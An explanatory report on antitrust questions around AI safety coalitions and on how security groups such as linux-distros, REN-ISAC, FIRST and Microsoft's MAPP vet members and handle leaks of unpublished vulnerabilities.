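Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A single company can usually choose its own partners. But when competitors jointly exclude another company, they may deny it something it needs to compete, and customers may have less choice or face higher prices. The risk depends on what members receive. A company excluded from OpenSSF can still use the code OpenSSF publishes, but one excluded from a group with early access to a powerful model could fall behind.

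Critics have already made this complaint about Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary from aicentral, cites an April 2026 ProMarket analysis arguing that the project could violate the Sherman Act. The commentary stresses that participants got exclusive access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could reply that limiting access makes misuse less likely, but a court might not accept safety as a justification for harming competition. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision arguably rules out weighing competitive harm against other kinds of benefits. A group would be legally safer if it could show that its admission rules were necessary for its work and that it applied them equally.

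Companies also have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors than they used to. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration and did not replace them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained in a submission to the agencies. The agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny could deter laboratories from even clearly beneficial cooperation. Lawfare published a proposal for Congress to create a safe harbour for safety work, possibly modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

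On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow development of the most capable models and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of the proposal. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

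Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs relied mainly on the fact that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed with proposals by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 12 September. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that the plaintiffs traced the alleged coordination to a statement that leading laboratories had signed in July.

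The lawsuit is about the pace of development, and exchanging warnings about attacks is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down. But the lawsuit shows that companies can face a private claim whatever the antitrust agencies think. Official guidance could reassure members about what the agencies would do, and a court might find it persuasive, but it would not prevent customers from suing.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts on whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One expert warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards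 in the name of safety. Another thought explicit coordination did require an exemption or guidance. A review letter could cover a security group's membership rules and its plans for sharing information, though the Chamber did not ask about admission to such groups.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The same questions arise over a new body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been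 reported by early December.

The companies based the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. FINRA works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the companies had also wanted federal oversight at first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that this effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

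The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unclear in September, as were its membership terms, according to 李's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta and many open-model developers were expected to be outside the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority itself would write the benchmarks for deciding which models needed evaluation.

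If these companies were left out at first, they would avoid the cost of the tests, but they could be hurt if customers began to demand a certificate that only evaluated models could get. 李 reports concern that the authority could become a barrier to entry and leave some competitors, especially open-model developers, with little say over its standards. Giving outside companies a vote on the benchmarks, or a right to appeal results to someone independent of the founders, would reduce that risk. Neither safeguard appeared in the September reports of the plan.

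## How established security groups check applicants

The AI coalitions are young, and their published rules contain few checks on the people who will handle secrets. Older security groups have shared unpublished flaws and reports of attacks for years, and some have written down in detail how they decide whom to trust. Their checks can establish an applicant's identity, competence and reputation in the field. An applicant can pass all of them and still be subject to a law that conflicts with the group's rules, as happened at linux-distros and FIRST.

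### linux-distros: nine criteria

The distros list in the Pixpack example has a Linux-only counterpart, linux-distros, which follows the same rules. Someone reporting a flaw that affects only Linux can write to linux-distros and leave out the makers of systems such as FreeBSD and Oracle Solaris. The administrator of both lists, who posts under the pseudonym Solar Designer, set out nine criteria for new members in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (2017), which still apply.

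Three of the criteria concern whether the applicant needs the warnings. The applicant must make an actively maintained Unix-like operating system with substantial open-source parts and have users outside its own organisation. It must also do more than repackage another distribution, unless it can show that joining would let it release fixes sooner. A fourth criterion concerns competence. For at least a year, the applicant must have fixed security flaws in public and released each fix within ten days of the flaw becoming known. Members often get about a week's notice, which would be of little use to a distribution that takes months to ship a fix.

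The other five requirements are about working with the group. Applicants must take part in public security communities, accept the list's policy, help with its chores, be able to handle encrypted email, and find someone to vouch for them.

Most of these rules keep the list small without anyone having to judge an applicant's honesty. They also hinder impostors, who would have to run a real distribution with real users for a year, although a well-funded state could do this.

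Only vouching deals directly with trust. The person who vouches can be anyone already on the list, or someone outside the applicant's organisation who has been active for years on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source flaws. Solar Designer asked members to vouch only for people they were confident would use the list properly. Once admitted, a member can vouch for colleagues, so a whole team can join on the strength of a single outside opinion. According to a 2012 message in the oss-sec mailing list archives, Red Hat had seven subscribers and Ubuntu had six, while most distributions had one.

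Applicants post their answers to the criteria on oss-security, where anybody can comment. People who have worked with an applicant can object, but they have to do it where the applicant can see. The group also used to announce each person who joined or left, and some people complained that this made subscribers targets.

Membership belongs to the distribution, but Openwall subscribes only individuals. The mail server encrypts each message separately to every subscriber's key, and the list does not accept addresses that forward mail to a group, so a company cannot add other staff, such as its sales department, without Openwall knowing. A subscriber may share information with a colleague who needs it, but the colleague must first accept the same terms. Encryption protects the contents of messages in transit, but subject lines stay readable, and a subscriber can still copy a message after decrypting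 it.

Members of the linux-distros list get less scrutiny once they have joined. In 2020 Kees Cook, a security contact for the Linux kernel, no longer had an official role on any member's security team and asked whether to stay subscribed. In *linux-distros membership adjustment/vouching*, Cook pointed out that the list had no criteria for continuing membership.

Solar Designer had hoped the chores would fill this gap, since a member that did its share would show it was still paying attention. There were 18 chores in 2017, from testing patches to chasing reporters about deadlines. But one of them, compiling statistics, lapsed after Gentoo and then Amazon had handled it. According to Openwall (2023), the administrator eventually compiled that year's figures, which covered 86 reports, and found a few mishandled issues that still had to go to the public list.

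### Embargoes and leaks on the lists

Most embargoes on the two lists end well before the 14-day limit. According to Openwall, the lists received 79 reports in 2025, with an average embargo of 6.95 days. Fiskerstrand's *(linux-)distros list use statistics* gave the same average for the 24 reports made between June and October 2017. Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports from January to October 2026. The average embargo rose to 8.62 days, but the median fell slightly, to 6.73 days.

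Nine reports in 2026 stayed off the public list for more than 15 days, which raised the average. Some of these delays look worse than they were. The longest, almost 58 days, was for a report about boot software that was eventually posted to oss-security labelled "AI slop". A flaw in the text editor GNU sed was public elsewhere after 11 days, and the message to oss-security followed three weeks later. But a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for encrypted connections was due to be published on 31 March and didn't appear until 7 May, 50 days after the report. The cap on how long reports can stay private evidently works only if somebody on the list insists on it.

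The statistics show embargoes that ended early, but they don't record leaks. In August 2026, the person who reported a flaw in uutils coreutils, a set of basic system commands, wanted it kept secret for a week. A day later, it turned out to be public already.

The embargo on Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux kernel flaws, lasted less than four hours. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to the kernel's networking mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May, Kim sent the details and an exploit to linux-distros and asked for a five-day embargo. Someone else published an exploit for one of the flaws that afternoon, so Kim released everything.

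Kim described the publisher as an unrelated third party who had acted independently, and The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that nobody knew who it was. The timing invites suspicion of a linux-distros member, but Kim's patches had gone to the developers' list before linux-distros was told, and a skilled reader could have worked out the flaw from them.

News of the two critical PHP flaws of October 2026 got out by several routes. Distributions heard about them on 19 October, three days before the planned release. The next afternoon, a consultant posted their CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant later apologised and explained that a contact, who had heard it from someone else, had said there was no embargo. PHP's developers moved the release forward by a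 day.

Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's account, reports that the security firm Calif, which had helped find the flaws, then published a video of its exploit by mistake. It adds that confidential advice to a few operators of critical infrastructure may have leaked, and that the software company Chainguard then released fixed software more than six hours early.

None of these accounts blames linux-distros, and at least one attacker did not need the list to learn of the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, two days before the list received its warning.

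Calif and Chainguard are real security companies with good reasons to know about the flaws, so a check on their identity or skill would not have kept them out. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release and said he had consulted other researchers first. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* more generally criticized people with privileged knowledge who scrambled to break the news, and companies that treat early access as a marketing asset. A group can hardly test how applicants will behave under commercial pressure before it admits them.

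### REN-ISAC, TF-CSIRT and FIRST

REN-ISAC shares threat information among universities, teaching hospitals and research networks. Under REN-ISAC's *Membership Guide* (2025), the institution is the member, but the group vets each person who takes part. REN-ISAC first verifies the position of a senior manager, such as the chief information officer, who then nominates staff. Nominees must be permanent, full-time employees with security duties, which excludes student workers. Consultants can qualify if their firm signs an extra agreement.

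Existing members then have at least six working days to object. Nobody has to speak in support of an ordinary nominee. Objectors can write in confidence to the membership committee, which investigates every case, so they don't have to argue in public as they would on linux-distros. One of the guide's imaginary candidates, "MrX", has the right job, but according to the guide he should not be admitted because he has passed on what other institutions told him about their incidents.

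This process gives access to material that is AMBER by default. RED material goes to a smaller tier called XSec. Candidates for XSec must first spend six weeks in good standing in the operations community, which is for staff who defend a whole institution. They also need two vouches from XSec members, at least one of them from another institution. Each voucher must tell the group how long they have known the candidate, how they have worked together, and that they personally trust the candidate. A friend's recommendation does not count as first-hand knowledge.

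REN-ISAC chose tiers because it wanted to serve thousands of people while maintaining a smaller group with higher trust. Its guide says that background checks are costly, that vouching fails at institutions whose staff nobody in the community knows, and that capable people with few contacts at other institutions often struggle to get into XSec, the higher-trust tier. But a patient spy could easily wait six weeks, and spies are trained to build the friendships needed for two vouches.

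REN-ISAC does considerably more than linux-distros to check members after admission. Any member may challenge another's fitness at any time. The committee periodically checks whether members still hold the same jobs and can ask for new vouches. An institution must report immediately if it suspends or dismisses a representative or has any other reason to doubt them. REN-ISAC can end a membership without notice.

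REN-ISAC also has a rule for the commercial conflicts that the AI coalitions face. Experts from companies or government can join as technical liaisons, but the committee rejects anyone whose occupation conflicts with the community's needs. An XSec member must sponsor each liaison, and the committee reviews the arrangement every year. Liaisons must also come from countries that are eligible for REN-ISAC membership.

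TF-CSIRT, a network of incident response teams that began in Europe, mainly checks applicants' identity. The OpenCSIRT Foundation's *Invitation Package for TI “Accredited” Status* (2025) gives a team three months to describe itself and its services. Someone from the team must show personal identification and prove that they may represent the organisation. They can do this face to face, or online with a cryptographic key that somebody certified after checking their identification. The team pays €800 once and €1,200 a year.

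TF-CSIRT accreditation confirms that a statement came from the team and is up to date. A separate certification covers whether the statement is true, so an accredited team could claim a round-the-clock service that it does not provide. TF-CSIRT can send someone to check, but only as a last resort. It routinely reminds teams every four months to confirm or correct their details, and a team that keeps ignoring these reminders faces suspension.

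FIRST, the global forum of incident response teams, has adopted part of this framework for its own admissions. Applicants need two sponsors, a site visit and a maturity assessment, which examines how a team is organised and run. Because site visits are routine, FIRST has a better chance of detecting a team that does not actually operate.

| Check | Group | What it verifies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
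| A year of prompt public fixes | linux-distros | Competence | A skilled team's purpose |
| One vouch | linux-distros | Reputation | Colleagues who join later on the first person's word |
| A share of the chores | linux-distros | Conduct | Anything a member does outside the list |
| Six weeks in good standing | REN-ISAC's XSec | Conduct | Someone prepared to wait |
| Two first-hand vouches | REN-ISAC's XSec | Reputation | A voucher's misjudgement |
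| Identification and proof of authority | TF-CSIRT | Identity | False claims about the team's work |
| Two sponsors | FIRST | Reputation | Changes after admission |
| Site visit | FIRST | Identity and some competence | What staff do after the visitors leave |
| Maturity assessment | FIRST | Competence | Intentions |

### openEuler's application

openEuler is a Linux distribution that Huawei started. Aron Xu applied to linux-distros on its behalf in 2023, and the public discussion soon moved from the nine criteria to international politics. On 23 December Solar Designer summed up the arguments in a long message, which Seletskiy (2023), in *linux-distros membership application of openEuler*, quoted in full.

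The opponents worried mainly about US law. Demi Marie Obenour feared legal trouble for anyone who sent an unpublished flaw to a list that included openEuler. Obenour wanted a body such as the Linux Foundation to state publicly, in terms a non-lawyer could understand, that this was safe, but said even that might not be enough. Igor Seletskiy, who runs CloudLinux, a list member, pointed out that Huawei was on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

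Xu replied that the United States had no general ban on dealing with Chinese organisations and that its export rules did not cover published open-source software. Under those rules, information also counts as published if the sender intends it to become public, and everything on linux-distros is meant to be public within two weeks. The Linux Foundation had already taken a similar position on early-warning lists run by its own projects.

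Two other participants wanted the list to consider only technical and security questions. Another observed that it might already have subscribers from sanctioned countries.

Solar Designer, who administers the linux-distros list, thought openEuler almost met the nine criteria but still needed someone to vouch for it. If only the criteria counted, the list would have to accept it. The legal fears seemed unjustified to Solar Designer, who is not a lawyer. They could still do harm, because the list depends on people choosing to send it their findings, and frightened researchers might stop. Solar Designer counted two to four votes on each side, thought neither side had a clearly better argument, and advised against admitting openEuler for the time being.

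The message also described compromises. A separate list without controversial members would have left reporters with four addresses to choose from. Publishing all of the list's private discussions after a delay would have strengthened the case under export law but discouraged some contributors.

About twenty minutes later Seletskiy raised a different objection. A 2021 Chinese rule required flaws to be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, including the affected product and version and the flaw's technical characteristics and scope. Seletskiy was working from a translation and did not claim to understand the exact terms. As he read it, Chinese members would have to tell their government about some of the list's flaws before publication.

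The Linux Foundation's position did not resolve Seletskiy's objection, because it covered whether an American may disclose a flaw to a Chinese recipient, not what the recipient must do afterwards.

In the same thread, Patrakov (2023) asked whether China was the only country with such a rule. He noted that ALT Linux, a Russian distribution, was already on the list, and wondered whether existing members could certify that no law obliged them to disclose the list's messages. Solar Designer knew of no US sanctions against ALT Linux and preferred not to demand a certificate, but to let members promise to follow the list's policy and bear any legal risk themselves.

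openEuler did not get in. Its name is missing from Openwall's member list as it stood in May 2025, and Openwall (2025) shows that the only change to that list between July 2024 and July 2025 was the removal of Chrome OS. Solar Designer had expected the question to come back, with good reason. In October 2023 someone from a firm that called itself one of China's largest cloud providers had also asked how to join, as public1020 (2023), in *How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?*.

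### China's two-day rule and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Replying to Patrakov, Solar Designer (2023) compared the Chinese rule with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, then still a proposal. The draft's 24-hour deadline for manufacturers to report flaws in their products was shorter than China's, but it applied only to flaws that attackers were already exploiting. A manufacturer that found any other flaw in an open-source component had to tell the component's maintainers, which linux-distros policy encourages anyway.

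The EU adopted the act in 2024 and kept that distinction. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents that affect a product also require a warning within 24 hours.

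If China's rule applied to one of the distributions that heard about Pixpack on the Wednesday, the ministry would have known by Friday, four days before users could install the fix. An EU manufacturer would have had to report to its government only if somebody was already attacking Pixpack. The maintainers would probably then have published straight away, since secrecy would no longer have protected anyone. For this reason, Solar Designer expected EU members to be able to obey both the law and the list's rules.

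The two laws carry different risks for users. If a government learns only of exploited flaws, at least one attacker already knows about each of them. A government that is told of every flaw also learns of some that attackers may not have found yet, and it may have its own hackers who could use them. The people who run the list cannot find out what a ministry does with a report. Microsoft has since limited what some Chinese partners receive from its own advance-warning programme.

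Suppose that openEuler's security team is completely honest, that everyone on linux-distros knows it, and that the team promises to follow the need-to-know rule. If the law applies when the Pixpack warning arrives, the team must either report the flaw, which counts as a leak under the list's policy, or stay silent and break the law. Employees in China would face the penalty for staying silent, and the list has no way of protecting them. More vouches wouldn't resolve this conflict, because nobody doubts the team's sincerity and vouches would only add evidence of it.

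Patrakov's certificate would have exposed the conflict before admission, but only for laws that members knew about and were free to discuss. It would also have favoured dishonest teams, who would be willing to sign it when honest teams would refuse. TF-CSIRT accepts the conflict by requiring its accredited teams to protect sensitive information "subject to local law". A team that obeys a disclosure order therefore keeps its promise, but the sender of the information loses the protection.

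### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

Legal conflicts can also arise from the laws of a group's own country. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and FIRST, which is incorporated there, suspended the company's membership that September. The suspension followed from the export restrictions rather than from any finding that Huawei had leaked something, and sponsors and site visits played no part in it.

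The Linux Foundation, also American, decided that the same restrictions did not stop its projects from working with Huawei. The difference may be partly due to the kinds of information the two organisations share. The foundation's argument depends on openness, and it advised projects to publish even their confidential security discussions once a fix was available. Incident response teams also exchange information they never intend to publish, such as victims' names, so they can less easily make this argument. Four years later, one objection to openEuler was still that Huawei was on the Entity List.

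### Giving less notice, or none

A group that does not want to exclude people by country can instead give members less notice before a flaw becomes public. ISC, which maintains the widely used BIND 9 name server, wrote to the lists about BIND flaws six times between January and October 2026, each time with less than two days' notice. A member required to report flaws to a ministry within two days would not yet have reached that deadline when the flaw became public. But the short notice left distributions little more than a day to prepare their fixes.

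The Linux kernel's security team gives nobody advance notice of flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wrote in a May 2026 message quoted on Hacker News (2026) that if the team told anyone early, it would have to tell everyone about everything. He added that giving no advance notice was the only policy that "all the legal/governmental agencies" had accepted. Researchers may still write to the linux-distros list once the kernel team has a fix, so whoever found the flaw decides whether to trust the list's members.

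## When admitted members leak: Microsoft's advance-warning programme

Unlike the Linux kernel's security team, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products before releasing fixes. It has done so since October 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). In 2012 it expelled a member for breaking its confidentiality agreement. It later investigated whether members had helped the attackers who broke into Exchange servers in 2021 and SharePoint servers in 2025.

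### What members promise and receive

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday. As in the Pixpack example, attackers can then compare the old and new files to find the flaw. Companies that sell antivirus and intrusion-prevention products used to make the same comparison to learn what to block, so they started no earlier than the attackers. Microsoft set up MAPP to give these companies a head start, according to Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the programme. MAPP also helps customers who test each update on their own systems before installing it.

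A MAPP member cannot repair Windows the way a Linux distribution can repair its own software. Instead, it writes a signature, a rule that lets its product recognise and block an attack. Microsoft gives members a technical description of the flaw, steps for checking whether a file or network message would trigger it, and signs of an attack, such as log entries. It may also provide a proof-of-concept file, which is harmless in itself but contains the exact condition that triggers the flaw. Members use this file to test their signatures, but an attacker could use it to learn how to reach the flaw.

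Membership is free. Under Microsoft's current terms, an applicant must provide commercial security products or services that protect Microsoft's customers, and must write its own protections rather than buy them. It must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe. It may not make or sell tools for attacking networks, which excludes makers of penetration-testing software. After each Patch Tuesday, members send Microsoft one report within about 10 days on how useful the data was, and another at 30 days on which flaws they covered and what their products detected. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that do too little.

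Most of these conditions test whether a company would be useful. The ban on attack tools comes closest to testing its intentions, but Microsoft applied it flexibly from the start. Reavey (2008), then director of Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that a company with a sound defensive business and some questionable activities could still be admitted after a risk analysis. He expected the damage from admitting the wrong company to be limited, because members would get the information only shortly before the fix came out and would have little time to misuse it.

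That period has since grown for the most trusted members. Under an older version of Microsoft's terms, new members got 24 hours' notice and experienced ones got five days. Members of a third, invitation-only tier sometimes heard weeks ahead, according to an April 2021 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Membership has also grown. Reavey guessed that 20 to 40 companies would join by launch, Bloomberg counted 81 in 2021, and Microsoft now puts the number at more than 100.

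### 2012: a file its finder recognised

In May 2011 the Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling one computer from another. He sold it to the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the affected companies. That November Microsoft built a proof-of-concept program using the packet of data he had supplied. It released the fix, MS12-020, on 13 March 2012, about 24 hours after briefing MAPP members.

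Within two days, code that crashed unpatched Windows machines was circulating on a Chinese website. Auriemma recognised his own packet in it. He had edited the packet by hand, and Errata Security's *The MAPP zero-day protection scam* (2012) explains how those edits identified it. One field in a Remote Desktop message normally contains the bytes 02 01 00, a zero stored in one byte. Auriemma had written 02 04 00 00 00 00, the same zero stored in four. The code on the Chinese site contained all his changes, and somebody who had worked out the flaw from Microsoft's patch would have had little reason to choose the longer form.

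His packet had passed through both the Zero Day Initiative and Microsoft, so either could have been the source. But iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code* reported that the code also contained the text "MSRC11678", a reference to the Microsoft Security Response Center. This suggested that the code came from the program Microsoft had written, and that the leak came from Microsoft or a company it had given the program to.

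Microsoft acknowledged that the proof-of-concept code for MS12-020 appeared to match what members had received (Wee, 2012, *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020*). In May it announced that it had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). The announcement did not explain how Microsoft had identified the company. One method would be to give each member a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file identifies its recipient. One of Bloomberg's sources said in 2021 that Microsoft had used such watermarks in the past, but it is not known whether they helped identify DPTech.

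DPTech sold firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems, so it was the kind of company the programme was meant for, and a check on its identity or products would have found nothing wrong. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* called the leak the programme's first violation and reported that Microsoft would not discuss its conversations with the company. The public statements don't establish DPTech's motive, or whether its managers approved the leak, an employee acted alone, or someone was careless with the file.

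The damage seems to have been limited. The fix was already out when Microsoft learned of the code, and iTnews knew of no public exploit that could take control of a machine rather than crash it. But the leak saved attackers some work. In a blog post quoted in Redmond Magazine's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* (2012), Auriemma wrote that a proof of concept makes it obvious how to trigger a flaw, which can remain unclear even after comparing patched and unpatched files has revealed the flaw.

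### 2021: Exchange

The case of Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, is harder to judge because the attacks began before any known notice to members. According to a timeline by KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the security firm Volexity traced the attacks back to 3 January 2021. The earliest known report to Microsoft came two days later from another firm, DEVCORE. For several weeks the attackers attacked selected targets. Then, on 26 and 27 February, they began scanning the whole internet and planting backdoors in any vulnerable server they found. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March, a week earlier than planned. By 5 March at least 30,000 organisations in the United States had been compromised.

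Microsoft had told some members about the flaws shortly before the mass attack. Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft notified the top tier around 18 February. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*, reported that proof-of-concept code went out on 23 February and that attackers' tools from 28 February resembled it. Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. Four members said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, some without being asked.

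A leak from these notices cannot explain the January attacks, because those attackers had either found the flaws independently or got them from another source. A leak could explain why the attackers' tools resembled Microsoft's code, but so could a theft from DEVCORE or Microsoft, since both had held a working exploit since January. Microsoft said it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft investigates whether leaked proof of concept*.

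The sudden change of pace could also have a simpler cause. Nick Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, suggested that the attackers either knew or guessed that their exploits would soon be worthless. That would have given them a strong reason to break into as many servers as they could before the patch arrived. They needed to know only its approximate date, which a member could have let slip without passing on any code.

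Microsoft did not publicly identify a leaker. Two people familiar with its review told Bloomberg in April 2021 that the company was unlikely to remove any Chinese members despite the possible leak, though it might share less with them.

Microsoft had removed Qihoo 360 from the programme the year before because the United States had put the company under export controls, much as Huawei lost its membership of FIRST. In 2019 Microsoft had named Qihoo 360 among the programme's top contributors.

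### 2025: SharePoint

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. The 2025 attacks affected servers that customers ran themselves, not the version in Microsoft's cloud. They began with a flaw that a researcher had demonstrated at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative. The initiative had also bought Auriemma's flaw, under an earlier owner. Briefly's *Blame a leak for Microsoft SharePoint attacks* describes how contest winners explain their method to the software's maker in a private room. Dustin Childs, the initiative's head of threat awareness, gave the dates of the member notices, as reported in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

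| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Dinh Ho Anh Khoa breaks into SharePoint at Pwn2Own in Berlin and wins $100,000 |
| 24 June | MAPP members receive their first notice |
| 3 July | Members receive a second notice |
| 7 July | Members receive a third notice; earliest attacks that Microsoft has identified |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a fix, which turns out to be incomplete |
| 19 July | Microsoft publicly warns of active attacks |
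| 21 July | Microsoft releases the final fixes |

The attackers sent a request that got past the login and then planted a script that stole the server's cryptographic keys. Microsoft attributed the attacks to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to a third group based in China, Storm-2603. Storm-2603 also installed Warlock ransomware, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025).

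Counts of the victims differ. Early reports mentioned more than 100 servers. In August, a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal put the number at more than 400 government agencies and corporations, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, gave it as more than 400 servers. Neither identified who did the counting. The two figures are not equivalent, because one organisation can run several servers.

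Childs thought someone in MAPP had most likely used the notices to write the exploit. He pointed out that the exploit worked a day before the patch was released and kept working afterwards. Members had known about the flaw for 13 days when the attacks began, long enough for a skilled team to write an exploit. Most of the attack traffic came from China, where at least a dozen members were based.

Each of these points has another possible explanation. An exploit can still work after an incomplete patch even if its author knew nothing about the patch, and Microsoft conceded in *Guidance for Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* that its July update had only "partially addressed" the flaws. Traffic from China suggests where the attackers were, but Chinese state groups can find flaws themselves. They may also have had a hint, since hacking contests usually announce their results straight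 away. Other researchers therefore probably knew in May that SharePoint could be broken into, and roughly how.

The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. The patch came 53 days after the contest, and members knew about the flaw for the last 14 days. An attacker with no inside help who started on a random day in those 53 would still have had about a one in four chance of starting after the first notice.

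The leak may not have come from a MAPP member, because the researcher, Microsoft and the Zero Day Initiative all knew about the flaw before any member did. Childs was well placed to know when the notices went out, but his own organisation was one of those that could have leaked it. A thief might also have taken the information from an honest member, in which case it would have leaked through MAPP without any member breaking a promise.

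A leak by a member is a plausible explanation and may be the best single one. But nobody has published evidence like the file that exposed DPTech, which could be matched to what Microsoft had sent out. In August 2025 David Cuddy, a Microsoft spokesman, did not comment on the findings of the company's investigation and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington policy institute, argued that Microsoft's decision to restrict Chinese members appeared to confirm that Beijing was passing their information to its hackers. However, Microsoft could have restricted them as a precaution, without proof that a member had leaked. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, thought the attention on China's hacking had probably put Microsoft under pressure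 to act.

### Unnoticed leaks and prevented attacks

Microsoft has sent more than 200 monthly rounds of warnings since 2008, and the public record contains one confirmed leak and two suspected ones. The true number of leaks could be much higher. The 2012 leak came to light because someone posted the code on a website where the flaw's finder could examine it. An intelligence service with the same code would more likely use it quietly against a few targets. Investigators who later discovered such an attack might well assume the attackers had found the flaw themselves.

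The benefits are just as hard to count. Van Horenbeeck wrote that they "far outweigh the risks" but gave no figures. Microsoft collects data on what members' products detect, which could show how many attacks they blocked. But most members would eventually have written a signature without any warning, so the programme made a difference only for attacks that arrived in the hours or days before they would have done so.

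Errata Security doubted that members made good use of the advance warning, arguing that many wrote signatures that recognised little beyond Microsoft's proof-of-concept file. In the Remote Desktop case, a signature for Auriemma's unusual six bytes would have caught the leaked code but missed an attacker who wrote the zero in the ordinary way. The post's author had once written signatures from the same kind of file and estimated that his team caught about two in three exploits that used a different pattern. He had also developed a rival to the product he criticised most, and several readers disputed his account of that product. If he was right about the weaker products, Microsoft was risking a leak for protection that a competent attacker could easily avoid.

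### Less information for members in some countries

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries where companies must report flaws to the government. These countries include China, where a 2021 rule gives companies two days to report. Members there now receive a general written description instead. Cuddy said in August that they would get it at the same time as the patch, but under Microsoft's current terms they are due to receive it six hours earlier.

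| Tier | Notice under the older terms | Notice under the current terms | Open to members that must report flaws to a government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 24 hours | 6 hours, general information only | Yes |
| Entry+ | Did not exist | 24 hours | No |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | 5 days | No |
| Validate | By invitation, no published time | By invitation, no published time | No |

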